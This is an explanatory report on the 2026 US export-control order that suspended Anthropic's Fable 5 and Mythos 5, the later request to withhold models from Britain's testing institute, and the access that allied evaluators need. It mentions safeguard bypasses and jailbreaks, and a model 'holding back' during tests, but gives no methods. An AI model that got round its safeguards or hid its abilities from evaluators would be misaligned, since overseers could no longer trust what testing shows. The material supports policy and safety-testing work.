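# How nationality-based limits on frontier AI models affect allied safety testing and defence

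## What is a nationality-based limit on an AI model, and who tests models for America's allies?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. The models run in data centres and nearly everyone else uses them over the internet, so whoever controls the servers can decide who has access. A nationality-based limit is a rule that allows or denies access based on the user's citizenship.

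The United States applied such a rule to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and in September the White House asked developers to hold new models back from Britain's testing institute. The US government reversed both decisions within weeks. They mattered to allies partly because several allied governments run institutes that test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. The newest models can also find unknown flaws in software, so allies risked losing a useful tool for defending banks, hospitals and power grids.

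### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

The June order applied to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It presented the model as the most powerful it had made generally available, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group. Safeguards here are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks.

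Two versions of a model make sense because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. An engineer looking for weaknesses in her bank's software types roughly what a thief would type, so filters strict enough to stop the thief also get in her way. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users complained about Fable's filters. For defenders, it runs Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme. Such programmes give vetted organisations a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, before or instead of the public. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the reported early members. OpenAI has its own access tiers for security researchers, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that some of those researchers are unsure what kind of access they have.

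Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a user who gets past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, may reach some of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic also wrote that somebody probably would eventually find one, and that narrower jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry.

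### Four ways to limit access

A British security researcher who lives in San Francisco on a work visa and works for an American bank might want to run Mythos on the bank's code.

A limit by citizenship shuts her out and lets in the American at the next desk. Nothing about her work bears on the outcome.

A location-based limit applies to her wherever it is in force, whatever her nationality. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) mentions that Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China. A rule like that would block both her and any American colleague on a business trip to Shanghai, but she could still use the products in California.

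Under a limit by organisation, the researcher's access depends on the bank's status. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the June order, he cleared a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, so she was cleared if the bank was on the list. Some limits of this kind depend on where a company has its headquarters instead of on a list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule on AI chips that depends on whether a data centre's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If Washington had written a model rule that way, the researcher would lose access by moving to a Chinese-owned firm, even one in the same city.

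A limit by purpose depends on what the user does with the model. It would allow searching a bank's own code for security holes, but not writing break-in tools for a foreign spy agency. This kind of limit comes closest to what governments worry about, but it is the hardest to apply because the provider sees the request and has to guess the motive.

Real rules mix these criteria. Lutnick justified the June order by purpose but set the limit by citizenship. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of legal basis odd, since the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign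 nationals of every country, including Britain.

### From statute to licence

The order drew on export controls that Congress and the Commerce Department built for goods and know-how. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", here meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Exporters must get a licence before exporting some of these items, or exporting to some destinations or for some uses.

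The regulations cover "deemed exports" as well as machines and blueprints sent abroad. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The definition excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's own country, because an engineer can carry a design home in her head. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* observe that no method of disclosing sensitive know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory.

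People without American citizenship count as foreign persons unless they hold a green card (permanent residence) or are refugees or people with asylum who meet the statutory conditions. The British researcher is therefore a foreign person on her work visa and stops being one on the day she gets permanent residence. This makes "nationality-based" a slightly loose description of American practice. The definition also covers entities not incorporated in the United States, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, so a foreign government's testing institute is itself a foreign person, whoever works there.

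When a person has ties to several countries, BIS's general policy is to treat a deemed export as going to the country of their latest citizenship or permanent residence. In BIS's example, an Indian national becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Releases to that person then count as exports to the UK, even while the person is visiting Germany or the United States. If the person later becomes a British citizen and keeps Indian citizenship, the British citizenship counts because it is more recent. Boston College's *Key Definitions* describes the separate American rules for weapons, which are stricter and treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence.

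The ordinary deemed-export rule is fairly lenient towards citizens of allied countries. An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign national only if sending it to that person's home country would also require one, so a Briton in California could have any technology that Britain could receive without a licence. The June order removed this distinction between countries and treated Britons and Russians alike. Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the text quoted by Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

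The licence suits laboratories and factories. An applicant gives BIS each foreign national's name, address, citizenship and CV-style details, and in some cases a plan for physical security, information security and staff screening. An employer can do this for a handful of engineers, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for a consumer service like Fable, which Anthropic wrote that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

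Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. New controls normally go through a published rule and public comment, but the letter skips both and binds the company at once. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letters are confidential, and the public learned the wording of this one only because the press obtained a copy.

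Such a letter still needs a legal basis, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two for this one. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

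### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Everything above assumes that an export happens. With AI models that is the contested point.

A model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. Rozenshtein regards the weights as the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But Fable users never receive them; they send text to a server and get text back. Controlling only the weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign staff but hardly any customers. Rozenshtein adds that it might keep away some of the researchers who could fix the flaw that worried the government.

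BIS had faced a similar question long before about cloud computing, where customers rent time on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) told a company that the regulations did not cover this service because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask customers their nationality. BIS did keep a limit based on purpose, requiring a licence if the provider knows that its service will directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons. For missiles, BIS told the provider to consider the user's location rather than nationality.

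BIS issued two more opinions, in 2011 and 2014. The second, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with software that customers use on a server without downloading it, which is similar to how people use a hosted AI model. BIS reasoned that a foreign user of an American server sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. It applied this reasoning even to foreign governments using restricted encryption software. DeButts (2014) read the opinion as completing BIS's guidance for companies that sell software this way. A rule that BIS issued in 2016 is consistent with this reasoning. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in the rule that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

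Commerce could reply in two ways. One relies on a reservation in the 2014 opinion, where BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context" even though no software moves. Rozenshtein argues that a model's answers might themselves be technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using something that the regulations control, such as tools for a cyberattack. In the 2014 case, the server returned the customer's own data in processed form. A model that writes working attack code gives the customer something new, so the 2014 reasoning applies less neatly than it first seems to. But Lutnick's letter did not make this argument. It named the models, not their answers, and Mayer Brown found that it did not mention which controlled items the models were supposed to be necessary for.

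The other reply is that access may amount to a slow release of the model, because a rival can put an enormous number of questions to it and train its own system on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled person can, with much labour, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release of the model.

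Congress has acted as though BIS's power to regulate remote access were missing or in doubt. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. At that time, BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, reads the House text as broad enough to give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, while the Senate's version covers only rented computing infrastructure. The vote only suggests that BIS lacked this power, because a bill can also confirm a power that already exists.

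In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence for sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it. The rule also deleted the control-list entry for model weights, which came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation of the outgoing Biden administration. The government never enforced that regulation, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

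On balance, Commerce had a weak case for treating a query to a model as an export, and would have a much stronger one for treating the transfer of weights to anyone as an export. A foreign testing institute that queries a model on American servers can cite the cloud opinions, but one that asks for a copy to run in its own country is asking for an export on any reading of the law. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that the order went beyond the statute.

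### Who tests models for the allies

An allied evaluator is a testing body in a country allied to the United States. Some of these bodies get access to a model through the developer's goodwill, others through a contract or a law.

The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before the developer releases it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Several other national institutes and evaluators, some of them American, use its open-source testing software, Inspect. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access depends on goodwill, which is why a request from the White House was enough to interrupt it.

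The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power under the EU's AI Act to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. According to RUSI's analysis, developers are reluctant to open up to the Office because it is a regulator. The Office's powers also do not override licence requirements under American law.

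ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and helps them coordinate against attacks, and its interest in a model like Mythos is mainly defensive. It has no statutory right to a developer's model, so its access depends on what it can agree by contract.

Japan opened its AI safety institute in early 2024, Canada and South Korea opened theirs that November, and Australia announced one a year later. All four institutes rely on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models, but the science ministry enforces those duties, not the institute.

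Their American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body. It belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so one department both tests frontier models and licenses their export. Developers give CAISI models under voluntary agreements. According to RUSI's analysis, the government has rebuilt CAISI around national security, and a similar shift is under way in Britain. Britain's institute has replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

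An executive order of 2 June 2026 went further and invited developers to give the US government a preview of certain models before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. This is US-first access, which differs from a nationality-based limit because American agencies or organisations get a model before foreign ones, regardless of individuals' citizenship. The British researcher at the San Francisco bank could be among the first to use a new model if the bank is on the list, while an American working at the UK institute would have to wait with the rest of its staff.

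## What did the United States restrict in 2026, and how did each restriction end?

The executive order of 2 June asked developers to cooperate but did not prohibit anything. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from two models, and by September the White House was using informal requests. Headlines called both the June order and the September request a "ban", but they were different instruments.

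Only the June order was a nationality-based limit in the strict sense. It was binding, carried penalties and depended on the user's citizenship. In a staged release, a company gives a model to some organisations before others, sometimes because the government asked. The September request had no legal force and concerned one foreign institute.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Who went without | Legal force | Outcome |
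|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign persons by law, everyone in practice | Binding | Eased on 26 June, lifted on 30 June |
| 26 June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a small group of partners | None | OpenAI promised wider release within weeks |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only | Foreign organisations, including Britain's AISI | None | Anthropic promised to add foreign partners |
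| Reported 24 September | White House request to hold back new models | AISI, until the US had tested them | None | Reversed, according to a report on 11 October |

### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Most of the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with American defences. President Trump gave several agencies 30 days to step up protection of military, intelligence and civilian government networks. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

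Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the US government's early access as 30 days before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. But the order counts back from the release to other trusted partners. An allied institute that tests models before the public gets them is one of those partners, so the framework gives it access after the US government, although the order never mentions allies.

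Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to Axios' *Scoop*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had secured that limit because he thought licensing would end up benefiting the biggest laboratories. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, officials still had more than seven weeks to design the framework.

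### The order of 12 June

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. It required an "individually-validated" licence, which BIS grants for a particular transaction on application. The requirement applied to sending the models abroad, passing them from one foreign country to another, transferring them between users inside a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States.

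Lutnick's requirement would last "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply, Bloomberg reported from a copy of the letter. He made no exception for allied governments or for Anthropic's own foreign staff, so an engineer on a work visa could not use a model she had helped build.

A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The US government had used export controls on AI hardware before. This was the first time it had used them to take a commercial AI product off the market, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) points out.

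### Why an order against foreigners cut off Americans

American citizens and green-card holders could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An online service typically has a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Companies usually keep a product out of a country by blocking internet addresses there, but that would have let in foreigners living in the United States and shut out Americans abroad. Reliable checks would have required collecting passports or immigration papers from hundreds of millions of users.

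Business accounts made it even harder to establish users' nationality. The developer's contract is with a company, and the developer may not know which employee is using the model. Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which puts another firm between Anthropic and the user. Even an American company's account could have foreign users. Legion LegalTech, the customer that later sued, is a San Jose company whose software team includes Canadians working from Canada.

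*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12.25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

The total shutdown was Anthropic's decision, though Lutnick's order left it little room for any other. According to Mayer Brown's summary, Anthropic said that blocking only foreign persons was not technically feasible at short notice. The order had no grace period and mistakes could bring criminal penalties, so switching everything off was the safe way to comply. With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have managed something narrower, at least for Mythos 5, which had only a small number of partners. Each partner could have supplied a list of its American staff.

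### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited legal powers but gave Anthropic no specific account of the danger. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, which alarmed the administration, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

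The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. The administration also held that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the matter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different account at the July hearing. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing body in the same department, S&P Global reported.

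Anthropic disputed the danger on the evening of the order, writing that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

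After two weeks of testing with officials and Amazon, Anthropic reported on 30 June that several weaker models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

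Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, and it is the source for both CAISI's verdict and the comparison. But the comparison names the models, including competitors' products that others could test. The government's public case was much less detailed. It also fit poorly with a limit on foreigners, because a bypass that works for a foreign user works just as well for an American criminal. Such a limit is more consistent with wanting time to harden American systems, a reason that came up again in September.

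Some people in the industry suspected a different motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme hawkishness about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company's marketing, arguing that if a firm describes its product as a munition often enough, a government will eventually believe it.

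Two weeks later, the government also pressed OpenAI to limit a launch, which is some evidence against the theory that it had a vendetta against Anthropic. But it made only a request to OpenAI, whereas the order it gave Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. On 17 June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that an anonymous source close to Trump had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Britain got no special treatment before the controls ended for everybody.

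Britain had a better claim to an exemption than most countries, because AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch and was evaluating the models when it lost access to them. Granting an exemption would not have been technically difficult. Lutnick could have exempted allies in his letter, as ordinary export rules often do, or issued a licence for the institute, but the administration chose not to.

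The G7 summit took place in Évian, France, that same week, and Trump and Lutnick both attended. Governments discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced models, but it did not restore anyone's access at the time. After meeting company leaders at the summit, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, according to RUSI. The order stayed in force for almost two more weeks.

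### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, the Monday after the shutdown. On 18 June, the four House members who questioned the order's legal basis also asked Lutnick what would persuade him to withdraw it and who in the administration would decide. They requested an answer by 26 June in their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, citing "significant progress" and his decision that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the beneficiaries as major US firms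 and government agencies. Chatham House found no foreign organisation among them.

Switching the limit from citizenship to organisation also solved the verification problem, because Anthropic only had to recognise a few approved customers and did not need to know their employees' nationalities.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This order makes more sense if officials were worried mainly about who was using the model rather than about the bypass, since they could list the users of Mythos 5 but not those of a public product like Fable 5.

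The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Customers around the world regained access to Fable the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

Anthropic had made one technical change, which was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company reported that the classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research.

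It is uncertain which of these things ended the controls. The new classifier dealt with the specific complaint, but the 30 days Trump had given agencies to act on their own defences also ran out on 2 July. That timing fits the official's remark in June that hardening might take a few weeks. If lifting the controls really depended on hardening American systems, no change to Fable would have been enough by itself.

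Foreign users of Mythos 5 were still waiting for access after 30 June. Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended, but it had restored Mythos only to "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad. S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal. That seems wrong as a description of the law, since the legal restriction had ended, but it fairly describes the experience of foreign members of Project Glasswing, who now faced an informal restriction instead.

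### Did Fable return with nationality checks?

The website Corsummit (2026) gave a different account, reporting that Anthropic had restored Fable on 18 June with nationality-based access controls, identity verification in some places, tighter classifiers and compulsory data retention. If that were true, Anthropic would have solved the problem that caused the shutdown, and later governments could cite a working example of sorting users by citizenship.

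Anthropic's own notice contradicts it. Fable returned on 1 July to users "globally", and the notice lists the platforms, subscription plans and usage limits but mentions no check on nationality or identity. Anthropic could hardly have introduced such checks for so many people without telling them. In the same notice, it said the June shutdown happened because it could not verify nationality.

The date is also wrong. On 24 June, The Next Web still described both models as offline. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), another site that had published the claim, withdrew it on 22 June because the site could not substantiate it.

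Nothing in Anthropic's account supports the claim that Fable came back with nationality checks. Corsummit describes these supposed checks as restricting use by "verified location", which is a different kind of limit. The story may have spread because some of its details have a basis in fact. Anthropic tightened a classifier, though it announced this on 30 June. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, but that rule predated the order.

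### The Legion lawsuit

Legion, which builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and said it would seek a temporary block while the case went on. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI was advancing so fast that the company could never catch up after a suspension.

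*Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reports that the complaint relied partly on a contractual right to use Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review essay describes one of the complaint's legal arguments, that the model and its answers were "informational materials". American sanctions law protects such materials, including books and films, from some government controls. The argument would have raised a new question for a court, and a ruling that accepted it could have limited other attempts to keep AI services from foreigners.

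Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so no court ruled on it. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The order lasted 18 days, and the lawsuit was pending for the last seven. A government that withdraws a limit this quickly can avoid judicial review without intending to, and the limit can still seriously harm a small company while it is in force.

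### Staged releases: GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced a limited launch of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It had previewed the models to the government and, at the government's request, started with a few trusted partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step that would lead to broader availability within weeks. Axios reported that the company had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

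OpenAI did not need a licence, and the executive order could not have been used to require one because it ruled out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI's agreement was not entirely voluntary. It made the announcement two weeks after Commerce had effectively shut down a competitor's best product. Kessler openly connected the two in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path laid out in the executive order.

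Outsiders had difficulty knowing whom to ask about these restrictions. When senators wrote to the administration about model access in August, they addressed their letter to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, the president's science office and the National Cyber Director (US Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, announcing that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promising to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Britain's AISI did not get the model before launch. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. The EU agency ENISA did not have it either, although it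 had just begun testing the older Mythos 5.

Anthropic gave no public reason at first. The British government avoided criticising the company. Instead, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). At that stage it was reasonable to think Anthropic's decision was a one-off.

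### The White House request

That reading became much less likely on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Trump had met Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before Politico's report.

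A senior official told Politico that the administration made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Politico concluded that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and cited Mythos 5.1. It is unclear when the White House first made the request, so the link to the September launch is an inference, though a strong one.

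The official's claim about "every" model and AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra can both be true. The request was about the order of testing, so a developer could have let the US government test first, then AISI, and then released the model to the public. But if the American review ran until the launch, AISI would have had no time left to test, so a rule about who goes first can work as an exclusion in practice.

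The request had no statutory basis, and nobody has reported a penalty for ignoring it. It applied to an institute and everyone working there, regardless of citizenship. It was narrower than the June order in one respect, because it did not affect ordinary British customers, but its effect on AISI was similar, at least before a launch. Unlike Lutnick's letter, a request of this kind gives a customer such as Legion very little to challenge in court.

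This restriction was also brief. On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The evidence that this restriction ended is therefore weaker than for the June controls, whose end Anthropic announced itself. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the change a big win for Britain and relayed a report that the British government was preparing to push for international regulation.

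The Telegraph's report came two days after Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. So the administration was becoming more willing to regulate AI at home while it relaxed its position on British testing. Neither step gave allied evaluators any right of access.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended, and so, reportedly, has the request to hold new models back from AISI, but the powers behind them remain. Lutnick withdrew his order without conceding that he had lacked the authority to issue it, and the Legion case ended without a ruling on that question. Any developer could receive a similar letter as suddenly as Anthropic did.

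The October reversal restored the arrangement AISI had before September, in which American developers may share a model with it early if they wish. This report leaves open whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 before release, since developers may not have used that permission. Knowing whether it tested Mythos 5.2 would be the most informative, because The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether the treatment of Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Knowing about Gemini 4 would be less informative, because Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House request, and Google may never have received one.

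## What do allied evaluators learn from early access, and what do they lose without it?

Since October, American developers have again been free to show AISI a new model before launch. What AISI can learn depends on the access and support each developer provides. Pre-deployment testing can mean a week with a nearly finished model, or a month with the filters switched off, an explanation of the training and an engineer assigned to deal with problems.

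*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside access into the model itself, information about it, and time. It draws on published reports of past tests and research with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A government institute also needs a way to get flaws fixed before launch.

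With better access, testers miss fewer dangerous abilities (false negatives) and overestimate fewer (false positives). Both errors matter to an institute that advises ministers. A false alarm, for example, can lead thousands of companies to work on the wrong threat.

### Time before release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025, outside evaluators got one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

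In a week, testers can run existing tests and try known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They can find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, rerun those that failed or build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The lack of time matters most when a model has new abilities, because existing tests may not measure them.

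Longer tests require more supervision from the developer and may force it to postpone the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the testers end up assessing something different from the version it releases.

Giving the US government access first makes the timing harder. If it used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and AISI then had 20 business days, the developer would hold back a finished model for about two months. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept that delay often, and the obvious way to shorten it is to cut the ally's testing time.

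### A version without safeguards

A tester who asks a public model to break into a practice network may get a refusal. This is evidence that the safeguards work, but she still doesn't know whether the model could have broken in, which matters if someone later finds a jailbreak.

Developers can remove safeguards for testers by switching off the classifiers or supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse. They can also show testers the model's full written reasoning, which helps them tell whether it cannot do a task or is declining or holding back. Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because testers still see only the model's inputs and outputs.

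Grey-box access shows testers some of a model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but with the probabilities she can calculate how likely that answer is without having to see it. Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case.

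With white-box access, testers can examine and alter the model's internal calculations. Researchers have used this access to find dangerous abilities that they did not find by only questioning the model. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaks, because someone who can see enough of the internals may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers or inviting testers to their offices.

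Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates, and deeper access for large increases in ability or when the decision to release depends on the results. By that standard, evaluators need much more than a week with the public version of a model like Mythos.

### What the developer knows

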